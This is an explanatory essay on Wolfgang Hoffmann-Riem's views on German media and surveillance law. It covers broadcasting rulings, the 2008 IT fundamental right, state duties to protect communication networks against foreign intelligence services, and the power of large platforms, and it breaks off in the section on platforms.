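# Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem on protecting freedom in global communication networks and against platform power

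## Who is Hoffmann-Riem, and which ideas from German media law does he build on?

Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem (born 1940) is a German scholar of public law and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, which decides whether German laws and official acts comply with the constitution. He became a professor at the University of Hamburg in the 1970s and directed the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute there, from 1979 to 1995. He then served for two years as Hamburg's senator (minister) of justice. The Social Democrats nominated him to the Constitutional Court although he belonged to no party, and he sat in its First Senate from December 1999 to April 2008. His responsibilities there included cases on freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly, as well as data protection. Since 2012 he has been an affiliate professor at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg. Eifert (2020), in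 *Digitale Disruption und Recht*, a volume for his eightieth birthday, credits him with founding the legal study of innovation and says he also shaped the law of new communication technologies.

Communicative freedom is the freedom to express, receive and exchange information and opinions and to keep private communication confidential. Hoffmann-Riem argues that it depends on the security of the networks and services people use, and that the state must provide for that security against both foreign intelligence services and private companies. He set out this argument in a 2014 essay, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Most of the ideas behind it come from German broadcasting law, on which he had worked since the early 1970s. Another comes from a 2008 ruling on state spyware, in which he took part as a judge.

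### Defensive rights and tasks for the state

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, opens with a list of fundamental rights. These are most familiar as defensive rights, which an individual can use in court to stop interference by the state. Article 5, for example, protects freedom of opinion, information, the press and broadcasting, so a publisher can invoke it when the police seize a newspaper. German lawyers also ascribe an objective content to the same rights, meaning that they give the state tasks, whether or not an individual can sue. On this reading, the legislature can fall short of Article 5 if the law leaves people without a real chance to inform themselves, even when no official has censored anyone.

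The leading case on this second layer began in 1950, when Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, urged distributors, cinema owners and the public to boycott a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süss* under the Nazis. Two film companies sued, and a Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop under a clause of the Civil Code that makes people liable for intentionally harming others in breach of good morals. Lüth filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court and won. In *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958), the court held that fundamental rights mainly protect people against the state, but also form an "objective system of values" that applies throughout the legal system, including private law. It rejected both the view that these rights concern only the state and the view that the most important of them bind private persons directly.

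Lawyers call the result indirect horizontal effect, meaning that fundamental rights influence relations between private parties through legislation and the courts' reading of private law. Vague clauses, such as the one on good morals, are the "points of entry" for this influence. A civil judge who overlooks it violates the constitution as a public official, and the losing party can then bring a constitutional complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court kept its own role narrow by declining to correct other mistakes of private law. Stein points out in *Lüth and Elfes* that courts elsewhere have drawn widely on this reasoning.

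The duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*) obliges the state to guard people's rights against threats from private parties or foreign states, if necessary by passing a law before anyone has sued. It requires more of the state than indirect horizontal effect, which helps once a dispute between private parties reaches a judge. The Constitutional Court has considered the duty in cases about terrorist attacks, nuclear licensing, aircraft noise and chemical weapons on German territory. The Court generally leaves the choice of means to parliament and government, so a claimant who proves that the duty exists does not automatically get a particular measure.

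### Why the Court would not leave broadcasting to the market

In 1960 the German federal government founded a television company, and several of the Länder (federal states) objected. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped the project in its *First Television Case* (1961). It held that broadcasting is both a "medium" of public opinion and a "factor" in it, because every station shapes opinion by choosing what to air. Newspapers do this too, but many independent newspapers competed, whereas technical limits and very high costs kept the number of broadcasters small. The court concluded that neither the state nor any one social group should be allowed to control broadcasting, and that only a statute could reliably prevent this. A private company could also broadcast if its organisation let all relevant social forces have their say.

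Twenty years later, the question was whether this reasoning would still hold once scarcity ended. In the 1960s, the Saarland had become the first Land to open broadcasting to private companies. *Drittes Rundfunk-Urteil*, a short account by Germany's civic education agency, the bpb, describes how the Saarland government refused a licence to Freie Rundfunk AG, a company still being formed. An administrative court then asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Saarland's law was constitutional. In the *Third Broadcasting Case* (1981, BVerfGE 57, 295), the Court ruled that it was not, and Hoffmann-Riem has returned to the judgment's reasoning ever since.

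The judges began with the purpose of Article 5, which is to protect the process in which people form opinions by speaking and listening to others. Broadcasting freedom serves that process, so broadcasters cannot simply do as they like. Keeping the state out is necessary but not enough, because a station free of the state may still broadcast only one point of view. Therefore "a positive order is necessary", meaning rules on content, organisation and procedure which ensure that the existing variety of opinion is expressed. Parliament has to make the essential rules itself, because otherwise the executive would decide who may broadcast.

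The Federal Constitutional Court added that all this holds even when frequencies are plentiful and broadcasting is cheap. The judges held that nobody could be sure competition would succeed. A "market of opinions" might not emerge, owners with money and frequencies might gain an overwhelming influence, and a development that had gone wrong would be hard to reverse. Freie Rundfunk AG argued that the public stations already offered balance, and that private stations needed large audiences for their advertising and so could not afford to serve only one group. The judges answered that one-sided private programmes would upset the balance of the whole, and that the expectation that private stations would serve more than one group was too uncertain to rely on.

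The Constitution left Parliament fairly free to choose what would replace the market. Parliament could require each broadcaster to represent the relevant social groups in its governing bodies, or it could aim for variety across many stations. In either case it had to set minimum standards of balance, objectivity and mutual respect, provide for limited state supervision, and lay down fair rules for admission and for choosing among applicants. The Saarland's law left licences to the government's discretion and had no rules for choosing among applicants. Its advisory committee of up to thirteen members was meant to speak for the public, but it could hardly ever do more than discuss and recommend.

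This is a precautionary argument, and its strength depends on how bad and how lasting the feared damage would be. The judges made an exception for the press, where they accepted that history had produced a tolerable balance, so preserving the status quo might be enough. Anyone applying the 1981 reasoning to another medium therefore has to show that the medium is more like broadcasting than like newspapers.

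Hoffmann-Riem argued the next major case himself. He represented 201 Social Democratic members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, who wanted the whole of Lower Saxony's private broadcasting act struck down. In the *Fourth Broadcasting Case* (1986), the Federal Constitutional Court instead upheld the act's basic structure and accepted a dual system. Public broadcasters, funded mainly by licence fees, provide a comprehensive service to the whole population, and as long as they do so, private stations may meet a lower standard of breadth and balance. But the judges agreed with his clients that, because advertising money follows large audiences, private stations have to make programmes with mass appeal at the lowest possible cost and cannot be expected to cover the full range of opinion. The court struck down several provisions, including those that let a government authority decide on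 licences and allot airtime. It also required the legislature to add safeguards against any broadcaster's "predominant power over opinion", a phrase about private power that is still used today.

### What he took from these cases, and the rival view

In 2002, while serving as a judge, Hoffmann-Riem summed up his reading of this case law in *Medienregulierung als objektiv-rechtlicher Grundrechtsauftrag* ("media regulation as an objective mandate of fundamental rights"). He argues that in Germany the objective side of fundamental rights came first. The early freedom movements wanted a new order of society, without the privileges of princes, churches and estates, and legislation had to build it. Lawyers could later concentrate on individual claims because the legislature had largely done that work. In his view, the legislature has to take up this task again when conditions change fundamentally,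 as they did with the arrival of the information society.

He also adopts the Court's distinction between laws that limit a freedom and laws that give it shape. A rule against defamation limits speech to protect someone else's reputation, while a rule on access to broadcasting is meant to create the conditions under which many people can speak and be heard. A company cannot challenge a rule of the second kind simply as an intrusion into a freedom that was complete without it. In practice the two kinds can be hard to tell apart, and an applicant who is refused a licence will probably see the rule as a limit. The Court warned in its 1981 judgment that the mandate to shape broadcasting freedom confers no power to restrict it.

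On the rival view, media freedom is an ordinary defensive right of the broadcaster, which the state respects by not interfering. *Guaranteeing the programming mandate of public broadcasters and restraints on private broadcasters* sets out the premise of this view, that viewers know best what they need and choose freely among the offers. In the late 1990s the constitutional lawyers Friedrich Schoch and Christian Starck pressed for a return to this approach, which they regarded as the norm, and saw the dual system as an exception that needed justifying. European law gave them a further argument because it treats broadcasting as a service on a common market. Their position has an obvious strength, because a state that may organise the media for the sake of freedom also gains power over them, and German history gives reason to fear that.

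Hoffmann-Riem answers that the Basic Law promises freedom for everyone, and that one person's use of freedom easily reduces another's. Protecting freedom only against the state leaves private power untouched. He writes that the older liberal trust in the free exchange of opinions has suffered from experience with manipulation and with the "immense" positions of power that a market society produces. He therefore sees the state as both a guarantor against the abuse of private power and a possible abuser itself. He concedes that this requires great trust in the state, which he makes conditional on fair procedures, public criticism, independent courts and a strict ban on sorting opinions into welcome and unwelcome ones. He also doubts how much law can still achieve in a global network. This doubt weakens the case for regulation more than the complaint about state power does, because independent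 courts don't help if nobody can enforce the rules.

His proposals from this period give the state a smaller role than the principle may suggest. In *Thesen zur Regulierung der dualen Rundfunkordnung*, Hoffmann-Riem calls self-regulation indispensable for the media and wants the state to back it with safeguards. He also shifts attention from broadcasters to the businesses upstream, downstream and alongside them, where the task is to secure fair chances of access. He later raised similar concerns about large online platforms.

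### The 2008 ruling on secret online searches

The danger discussed so far was one-sided public communication, but the 2008 case was about the devices on which people write, store and send what they do not want to publish. In December 2006, North Rhine-Westphalia allowed its domestic intelligence agency to secretly break into computers. According to *Germany*, a report by the European digital rights association EDRi, the law was challenged by a journalist, a Left Party politician and several lawyers, including the former federal interior minister Gerhart Baum.

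Such an intrusion exploits a security flaw or plants spyware on the target machine. The agency can then watch how the owner uses the machine, copy its data and operate it remotely. It can also collect passwords and track the owner's internet use over long periods. Encryption does not prevent this, because the spyware can read text on the machine before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008), BVerfGE 120, 274, went through the existing rights and found a gap in each:

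| Existing right | What it protects | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of telecommunications (Article 10) | Messages in transit, and who contacted whom and when | It does not cover a search of the device's storage or surveillance of its use as a whole |
| Inviolability of the home (Article 13) | A private space | Spyware arrives through the network, wherever the device happens to be |
| Informational self-determination | A person's decision about the disclosure and use of personal data | A single intrusion opens a huge store of data, much of which the user cannot avoid creating |

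In a 1983 case about the national census, the Court had developed informational self-determination from the general right of personality. In 2008 it used the same source for a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, or IT fundamental right for short. The right covers systems that can hold so much varied personal data that access to the system reveals essential parts of a person's life, such as personal computers and phones with a wide range of functions. It applies only if users are entitled to regard the system as their own, alone or together with others. Besides the confidentiality of the data, the right protects the integrity of the system itself. The state interferes with that integrity as soon as it gains access that makes spying or manipulation possible, even if it has not read any files.

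The right still permits secret intrusion where specific facts point to an impending danger to life, limb or liberty, or to the foundations of the state or of human existence. The intrusion normally needs a judge's order, and the statute authorising it must protect the core of private life. The Court declared North Rhine-Westphalia's provision void because it was disproportionate and too vague, and lacked adequate safeguards.

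Hoffmann-Riem was one of the eight judges who decided the case, so when he defends the ruling he is partly defending his own work. Accounts of his career list it among the rulings he drafted, which fits his remit, but the judgment names no author. He left the Court five weeks after the decision.

Critics mainly objected that the Court did not need a new right, because the right to informational self-determination would have been enough. In *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des NSA-Untersuchungsausschusses am 22. Mai 2014*, his written evidence to the Bundestag committee on surveillance by the American NSA, Hoffmann-Riem (2014) replies that they misjudge the attack. The older right protects single acts of communication, but spyware takes over the whole device, before the user has written a message or after one has arrived, and whoever controls the device no longer needs to intercept anything. Protection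 can then work, if at all, only by covering the system itself, and it has to be in place beforehand.

The reply's argument about integrity is stronger than its argument about the amount of data. Collecting more data does not by itself call for a new right, since a court could treat it as a more serious breach of the existing right to informational self-determination, which the court conceded in its 2008 judgment already applies before any concrete harm. But an agency that alters a computer and leaves a security hole that criminals may use has done damage even if it never collects any data, and a right to decide about one's data does not readily cover that damage.

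Hoffmann-Riem concludes more broadly from the case that fundamental rights can, and sometimes must, take the form of system protection, meaning safeguards in the technology itself that do not depend on each user noticing and fighting each intrusion. He would also prefer to speak of systems that people use as their own rather than systems they own, since the wording then fits rented storage and remote services. The ruling, however, dealt with a German agency and a defensive right. The duty to protect appeared in it mainly as a reason for surveillance, because the state must also shield its population from terrorism. Hoffmann-Riem was soon working on extending that duty to the security of the networks. In June 2009 he lectured in Karlsruhe on the protection of personality and of infrastructure in networked communication, as the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Personality Protection by Constitutional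 Law* records.

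## What did his 2014 essay say about surveillance of global networks?

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the American National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collected communications worldwide, partly through internet companies and partly by tapping cables. On 24 January 2014, Hoffmann-Riem responded with an essay in the JuristenZeitung, a German law journal. Its title, "Freiheitsschutz in den globalen Kommunikationsinfrastrukturen", means "protecting freedom in the global communication infrastructures". These infrastructures are the cables, servers, software and services, mostly private and cross-border, that carry communication.

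He developed the argument further that spring. According to the Humanistische Union's *Deutsche Rechtspositionen zur Überwachungsaffäre* (2014), a Bundestag committee of inquiry started work on 3 April to establish how far the spying went, whether German authorities had taken part, and how to protect telecommunications better. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 5. Sitzung* (2014) lists three experts for the hearing on 22 May: Hoffmann-Riem, the law professor Matthias Bäcker, and Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court.

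Hoffmann-Riem says his written opinion of 16 May draws partly on the essay and goes beyond it, so some of the opinion's steps may not be in the essay. The essay did discuss the legal problems of Germany's own surveillance, and the law professor Fischer-Lescano cites it on that point in *Struggles for a global Internet constitution* (2016). The opinion is mainly about intelligence services. It deals with companies secondarily, as businesses that give the services access to their customers' data, willingly or under compulsion.

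### Data routes and German agencies abroad

German lawyers modelled the secrecy of telecommunications on the secrecy of the post. Letters and telephone calls travelled between two known places along fixed routes, so it made sense to tie their protection to territory. On the internet, software routes data according to traffic and cost, along paths the sender cannot predict. Aust, in another opinion for the inquiry, adds that even an email between two people in Germany is hard or impossible to trace, and that many domestic messages travel over foreign networks. Protection based on the route would therefore depend on chance, so Hoffmann-Riem ties it to the people communicating, who he argues deserve the same protection on a global network as on a local line.

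He therefore concludes that the Basic Law binds German authorities wherever they act. If the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service, taps a cable or server abroad, it interferes with the secrecy of telecommunications under Article 10, so it needs a statute that authorises and limits the interference. Article 10 protects everyone, regardless of nationality. A month after the hearing, he wrote in "Globaler Auftrag" ("global mandate"), a 2014 article for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, that the BND Act contained no such authorisation. He also denied that the BND could hand over raw data wholesale to partner services, even if the data concerned no Germans.

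The government and the BND disagreed, and in 1999 the Constitutional Court had left open whether Article 10 protects foreigners abroad. In June 2015 the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, the SPD-Fraktion (2015), called for a statute to close the gaps and forbid the BND from building a "data haystack" like the NSA's. Parliament passed a reform in 2016, but Graulich (2017), in *Reform des Gesetzes über den Bundesnachrichtendienst*, still found the constitutional position unclear. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2017), a civil rights organisation, then drew up a constitutional complaint against the new powers to collect foreign communications.

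The Constitutional Court decided that case on 19 May 2020 and adopted the position Hoffmann-Riem had defended. It held that fundamental rights bind German authorities beyond German territory, and that Article 10 and press freedom protect foreigners abroad against German surveillance. It found the 2016 rules unconstitutional and gave Parliament until the end of 2021 to replace them.

The judges allowed the BND to search large flows of data without suspecting anyone in particular, but required the law to define the purposes, cap the volume of data, filter out the communications of Germans and people in Germany, and protect confidential relationships. Before passing data to a foreign service, the BND must take a formal decision, record it, and check that the recipient will respect the rule of law. Papier's *Gutachtliche Stellungnahme* (2014) had stressed the Court's earlier case law against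 storing everyone's traffic data as a precaution. The 2020 ruling is compatible with that case law but still permits a good deal of surveillance without suspicion. Hoffmann-Riem's argument about territory therefore settles which rights apply, but does much less to determine how much surveillance those rights permit.

### When someone else is listening

The Basic Law does not directly bind foreign services or private companies, but German statutes bind them when they act in Germany. Hoffmann-Riem counts the criminal code and data protection law among the rules that give effect to fundamental rights. International law does not prohibit espionage as such, but Germany can punish it, and in his view spies cannot claim the immunity of the state they work for. Diplomats, however, have their own immunity. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung he mentioned media reports that the United States had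 accredited more than 200 intelligence staff as diplomats, which he would regard as an abuse.

These statutes help less when a foreign service taps a cable outside Germany. For such cases, Hoffmann-Riem relies on the state's duty to protect. He argues that protecting each individual separately would achieve little, because people rarely learn that someone has read their messages. For example, on 28 May 2014, within a week of the hearing, the Federal Administrative Court dismissed a lawyer's action against the BND's email screening because the lawyer could not show that the BND had captured any of the emails in question.

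He therefore relies on system protection, which he bases mainly on the IT fundamental right of 2008. He admits that the Constitutional Court had treated this right only as a defensive one. But it derives from the general right of personality, which also gives the state tasks, and he infers that the newer right does so too. He adds that Snowden's documents described manipulation of software and hardware that went much deeper than the German spyware at issue in 2008.

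Two provisions outside the list of fundamental rights are meant to strengthen the case:

- **Article 87f** requires the federal government to ensure adequate and sufficient telecommunications services. Its drafters mainly feared that private companies would neglect thinly populated areas. Hoffmann-Riem argues that a service is "adequate" today only if it also protects users against spying and manipulation.
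- **Article 91c** governs cooperation between the federal government and the Länder on their computer systems, including the security of those systems. Since authorities use public networks and communicate with citizens over them, he extends the concern for security to those networks.

He reads these provisions together with Article 10, the personality rights and the principle of democracy, and derives from them an overall task for the state to keep information technology systems working and secure. He says the state has this task whether or not a citizen can sue over it. Parliament can press a government that neglects it, and in some cases can take the matter to the Constitutional Court.

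His argument is weakest where it relies on Articles 87f and 91c. Article 87f is about supply, and he concedes that it covers the matter only to a limited extent. Article 91c is about administration. A reader who rejects his broad interpretation of both could still accept a duty based on fundamental rights alone.

The Constitutional Court took that narrower approach on 8 June 2021. Baden-Württemberg allowed its police to plant spyware on devices to read communications there. The complainants objected that this gave the police a reason not to disclose security flaws unknown to the manufacturer, which criminals could also exploit. The Court held that Article 10 and the IT fundamental right oblige the state to help protect communications and systems against third parties. The law must therefore regulate how authorities weigh the use of an unknown flaw against the danger of leaving it open.

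This confirms, without relying on Articles 87f and 91c, what he inferred from the 2008 ruling. But the Court did not require the police to report every flaw at once, nor did it forbid them to use unknown ones. It dismissed the complaint as inadmissible, partly because the complainants had not sufficiently shown that the existing rules failed to protect them. System protection is thus a constitutional duty, but so far it entitles citizens only to rules about risk, not to any particular level of security.

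### One email and three ways to obtain it

Suppose a woman in Hamburg emails a colleague in Munich, and the message travels through a cable outside Germany.

If the BND taps a cable carrying a message between two people in Germany, Article 10 protects both of them as a defensive right, wherever the cable is. The 2020 ruling also requires the BND to filter out their message because both people are in Germany. If the BND planted spyware on one person's laptop instead, the IT fundamental right would apply.

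If a foreign service taps the same cable, neither of them can assert German fundamental rights against that service. German criminal law applies to acts abroad only in certain cases. The German state still has a duty to protect, which might lead it to negotiate, prosecute where it can, or require better encryption. Hoffmann-Riem notes that if German authorities approved or tolerated the tapping, the interference also counts as an act of the German state, so the defensive right applies again.

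If the email provider hands over the message, fundamental rights have indirect horizontal effect, through data protection and telecommunications law. A foreign provider with a branch and business in the European Union must obey that law there, but may also face a contrary order at home. According to the Humanistische Union's *NSA-Ausspähungen und der demokratische Verfassungsstaat*, American services that obtain data in the United States can rely on American surveillance statutes. The provider must then break one country's law or the other's, and a German court can remove only one of the two obligations. If a German statute forces the provider to give the message to the BND, however, the state again interferes with Article 10.

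### How far the duty to protect reaches

Hoffmann-Riem argues that Germany has a duty to protect communication only if it has a link to Germany, which exists if the sender or the recipient acts there. The defensive right reaches further, because the BND must respect it even when two foreigners write to each other abroad. This difference makes sense because the state can always stop its own agency but has little power over another state's.

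He also says that German and European authorities have wide discretion over how to act, but he sees no good reason for them to do nothing, given the importance of free communication. He thinks the scale of the spying narrows their discretion further. In his view, police should use their ordinary powers to prevent crimes against the people spied on, and prosecutors should not lightly drop cases on grounds of public interest.

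Other lawyers accepted the duty but thought it required less. *BND ohne Gesetz*, Wilmes's radio feature on the hearing, reports that Papier also saw a duty to protect citizens against foreign services. His support is significant, though he and Hoffmann-Riem had sat together on the bench that created the IT fundamental right. *Internetregulierung* (Greve 2015) normally allows the state discretion even over whether to act against another state. Only complete inaction would certainly breach the duty. Greve worked at the Federal Interior Ministry but wrote in a personal capacity. The two positions differ little in theory, but a government could satisfy Greve's with very modest steps.

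Talmon (2014), in *Der Begriff der „Hoheitsgewalt“ in Zeiten der Überwachung des Internet- und Telekommunikationsverkehrs*, shows how modest protective measures might be. Talmon, who advised the inquiry on international law, counts Germany's joint initiative with Brazil for a United Nations resolution on digital privacy as one such measure. He sees no automatic duty to prosecute foreign agents, because the government may also consider national security. Yet he finds it hard to reconcile the duty to protect with German help for foreign services that collect data in bulk. Hoffmann-Riem agrees with him on this point. The duty is easiest to apply here, since Germany can end its own cooperation without anyone else's consent.

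Talmon's main objection is to Hoffmann-Riem's inclusion of human rights treaties as a further source of protection. The European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's civil rights covenant protect people under a state's "jurisdiction". Talmon argues that jurisdiction normally requires control over the territory where people are or physical control over the people themselves, and that control over their data is not enough. When the NSA stores the German chancellor's calls on computers in America, it exercises American power, but in his view the chancellor is still not under American jurisdiction. Otherwise, he argues, billions of people could bring complaints.

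The European Court of Human Rights has since rejected an important part of this reasoning. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), two people living outside Britain complained that British services might have intercepted their communications. The Court held that the interference with privacy occurs where the service intercepts, searches and uses the communications, so Britain was responsible for it. This strengthens Hoffmann-Riem's case against GCHQ but not against the NSA, because the United States is not a party to the Convention and denies that the UN covenant protects foreigners abroad.

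The Constitutional Court ruled on dangers from a foreign state on 15 July 2025, when it rejected a complaint by two Yemenis who had lost relatives in an American drone strike. They wanted Germany to do more to ensure that the United States respected international law when using its air base at Ramstein, where a station relays signals for drone flights. The Court recognised a general task of protecting fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even for foreigners abroad. This becomes a specific duty only if there is a sufficient link to German state power and a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating international law that protects life. The Court gave the government considerable room to assess the legal position and found no such danger.

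The ruling supports his claims that protection can extend to the acts of foreign states and that it requires a link to Germany. But it would be hard to derive a duty to protect against mass surveillance from the ruling, because reading someone's email does not threaten their life, and he accepts that international law does not prohibit espionage as such. The conditions in the ruling apply to foreigners abroad, so people in Germany may have a stronger claim, though the Court did not need to say how much stronger.

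### European law, consular protection and separate networks

Since Germany can do little alone, Hoffmann-Riem also looks for support in European and international law. The Court of Justice of the European Union had decided *Google Spain* on 13 May 2014, three days before he revised his opinion. A man in Spain wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about his debts when people searched for his name. The Court held that European data protection law applied, even though the search engine's operator was American, because Google had a Spanish branch that sold advertising. It also held that in some cases people can require a search engine to remove such links.

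Hoffmann-Riem concedes that the case was not about spying. He concludes from it that a global company doing business in Europe must follow European law, including when it cooperates with a foreign service. He adds that people need protection against foreign states as effective as their protection against companies. The first point follows from the judgment, but the second is only a demand, because the NSA has no advertising branch through which a European court could reach it. The ruling also burdens communicative freedom. Greve objects that it makes search engines weigh privacy against the public's interest in information, often without knowing the facts.

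European law proved useful against the companies. Hoffmann-Riem had proposed that the EU renegotiate or cancel Safe Harbor, an arrangement that allowed companies to send personal data to the United States. In October 2015 the Court of Justice declared it invalid in *Schrems*. As Fischer-Lescano records, the judges held that general access by authorities to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. The European Commission approved successor arrangements in 2016 and 2023, so the judgment changed the conditions for data transfers but did not end them.

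His argument from consular protection is bolder. In the *LaGrand* case, Germany sued the United States over two German brothers whom Arizona had sentenced to death without telling them they could contact their consulate. In 2001 the International Court of Justice held that the treaty on consular relations gives rights to individuals as well as states. Hoffmann-Riem wants to extend the underlying idea, that a state protects its citizens abroad, to citizens at home whose messages are intercepted abroad. The intercepting state would then have to make that protection possible.

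He acknowledges that this would require new international law, preferably treaties. *LaGrand* rested on a treaty the United States had accepted, but no such treaty exists for surveillance. Arizona also executed the second brother despite an order from the International Court, so the case is a poor model for enforcement.

Some of his proposals are technical. If nothing else stops foreign spying, the state could require that messages between Europeans stay on European routes, or support separate networks with better security. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung he also proposed a secure "Schengen cloud" for storing data in Europe, and said that Germany should not accept a trade agreement with the United States without effective protection against spying. Greve sees such routing plans as part of a wider trend towards national control of the internet, which Russia and China were promoting.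 European routes would also not stop European intelligence services from spying, and a message on an American provider's server would remain subject to American law. Hoffmann-Riem treats separate networks as a fallback if the global ones cannot be made safer, which seems right.

Fischer-Lescano doubts that a framework of individual rights is enough in either national or international law. He wants to secure the independence of whole areas of communication, protect whistleblowers and establish a right to use cryptography. System protection already serves these aims in part, but Hoffmann-Riem relies more on the state. This is a problem because the state he asks to secure the networks also runs intelligence services that break into them.

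### The intelligence reform of 2026

That conflict returned in November 2026, when the Bundestag was due to vote on a bill to reform intelligence law. On 12 November, the day before the scheduled vote, the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft and more than twenty other organisations urged members to reject the bill in an open letter, *Offener Brief* (2026). They said it would let the BND and the domestic intelligence service sabotage computer systems and interfere with data, software and digital infrastructure. Automated systems could launch countermeasures against cyberattacks before any human knew of them. The bill would also expand the BND's work inside Germany and permit large-scale automated data analysis.

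The government could also declare a secret "special case" if war or serious international tension were imminent. It would need the consent of the parliamentary committee that oversees the services, but not of the full Bundestag. The services would then gain deeper powers and fewer reporting duties, with no fixed time limit. The letter comes from opponents of the bill, who consider much of it unconstitutional.

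Hoffmann-Riem's principles could partly justify the power to interfere with systems. An intelligence service that disables a server during an attack may be protecting the networks, as the state's duty requires. But attackers often work through computers that belong to uninvolved people, and a service that wants to break into systems has a reason to keep security flaws open. The reasoning of 2021 would require rules for the conflict between protecting networks and keeping flaws open, and under the 2020 ruling fundamental rights would bind the BND even when its target is abroad.

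## Why does he see large platforms as a danger to free communication and democracy?

In his 2014 evidence on surveillance, Hoffmann-Riem treated companies mainly as a source of data for intelligence services, but in his 2022 book on law and digitalization he treats them as a danger in their own right. He writes that the largest platforms hold far more data about people than a state can obtain if it respects the rule of law. His main concern is information intermediaries, services such as search engines and social networks that select and order content produced by others for their users.

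He first uses economics to explain why a few companies grew so large, then argues that their size gives them power over communication. The economics is well established, but it is harder to prove that platforms change what people think.

### How a few companies became so large

Software or a search index costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy. Suppose a service costs €100 million to build, plus €1 for each user. With one million users the average cost is €101 per user, and with 100 million it is €2, so a small competitor can hardly match the price. Large platforms also benefit from network effects, which make many services more useful as more people join. Even a better messaging app is of little use to someone whose friends are all on WhatsApp. A large audience also attracts advertisers, whose money pays for further growth.

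High profits then allow a company to enter other fields, where its products can strengthen each other. Hoffmann-Riem calls these conglomerate effects. His example is Diem, Facebook's planned digital currency, which he saw as an attempt to gain influence over financial markets. Despite Facebook's wealth, its partners gave up the project in early 2022 after regulators resisted it.

Platforms also operate in multi-sided markets, which bring together different groups of customers. A search engine answers users' questions free of charge and sells advertisers the chance to reach those users. A competitor has to win over both groups. Finally, companies integrate markets that used to be separate. In a "smart" home, one system can connect heating, lights and appliances with the energy supply. This makes the home more efficient, but can also make replacing one part with another company's product expensive.

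Large companies can also buy innovative start-ups before the start-ups become rivals. German merger control often did not apply to these purchases, because the companies bought fell below its thresholds. Hoffmann-Riem concludes that market forces are very unlikely to correct such concentrations of power. In a 2020 essay in the volume edited by Eifert, he saw no prospect of structural restraint either.

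Later events partly contradict him. His book describes how the American Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and how a court at first rejected the claim because the agency had not shown a monopoly. In November 2025, after a trial, the same court ruled that Meta, as the company is now called, did not hold a monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Network effects had not kept TikTok out of the market, but TikTok had a wealthy Chinese parent company and YouTube belongs to Google, so the case is weak evidence about a small newcomer's chances.

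### Paying with data

People who use a search engine pay no money, but they give the company their attention and data. The company can use the data to improve its service and sell advertising, and can often share it with others if the user consents. Hoffmann-Riem regards this as barter between very unequal parties. Users know roughly what the service is worth to them, but not what it costs to provide or what the company earns from their data, both of which the company can estimate.

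In an ordinary market, prices let buyers compare offers and leave a seller who charges too much. A user who cannot see how much data a search takes cannot tell whether a rival would take less for the same answer. Consent does not solve the problem, because people agree to long standard terms that they rarely read and cannot negotiate. Hoffmann-Riem therefore holds that platform markets largely fail to correct themselves. He adds that if companies and users had dealt with each other through prices, the internet economy would very probably have developed without today's concentration of power.

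This last claim goes too far, because the missing price does not explain most of the concentration. It does explain why users cannot easily judge the deal they are getting. But Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, which he lists among the most powerful companies, earn much of their money from paying customers. Network effects and low copying costs also concentrate markets where customers pay.

He concedes that it is extremely difficult to set a price for data, because their value depends on how a company combines and uses them. He also concedes that users normally cannot claim a share of the full profit, because one person's data contribute little to it. Since 2022, German consumer law has treated personal data much like a payment in many contracts for digital services, but it does not help users find out what they are giving in exchange.

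Hoffmann-Riem prefers a different remedy, which the European Parliament proposed in 2017 for a planned regulation on electronic privacy. If users refused to give data that a service does not need, the provider would have to offer them another fair and reasonable way to use the service, such as paying a fee. He wants an independent body with access to the company's calculations to check whether the alternative is fair. The regulation never passed, and the European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025.

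### From market power to power over communication

Hoffmann-Riem argues that economic power over platforms is also power over information, which companies can use to influence people's experiences, values and behaviour. This influence affects how public institutions work. A dominant manufacturer can overcharge its customers, but a dominant social network also decides which of its users' messages other people see.

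He draws on the sociologist Ulrich Dolata, who describes the leading internet companies as organisers of markets and of much private and public conversation, and on the law professor Heike Schweitzer, who calls platforms "private legislators". eBay, for example, has rules on how its users make contracts with each other, Airbnb on how guests cancel a booking, and Uber on the terms of a ride. Platforms also build rules into their design, such as in rating systems and payment methods. Users have almost no say in these rules before they apply, whereas a parliament debates its laws in public and answers to voters.

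Hoffmann-Riem speaks of "governance without government" and writes that the large companies' influence on society exceeds that of democratic states in several respects. The comparison has limits, because no platform can tax or imprison anyone, and courts can review its rules. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that Facebook may delete posts and block accounts under its own standards only if it tells users about a deletion, at least afterwards, and gives them notice, reasons and a chance to reply before blocking an account.

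He also argues that democratic states have become more transparent and given up some of their power, partly through privatisation, while companies keep their data, methods and business links largely secret. He cites Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who in 2021 used internal documents to support accusations about how the company keeps users attached to its services. The contrast is too simple, since states also run the secret services he criticised in 2014. But corporate secrecy is a real obstacle for anyone who wants to check a platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that a company can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

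### What he claims about opinions and elections

Hoffmann-Riem writes more cautiously about political opinion than about power. He describes how companies steer users by ranking posts, ordering search results, suggesting search terms and choosing default settings. He thinks this steering goes much further than newspapers' selection of information, because companies can build a profile of each user from past behaviour and adapt what they show to it.

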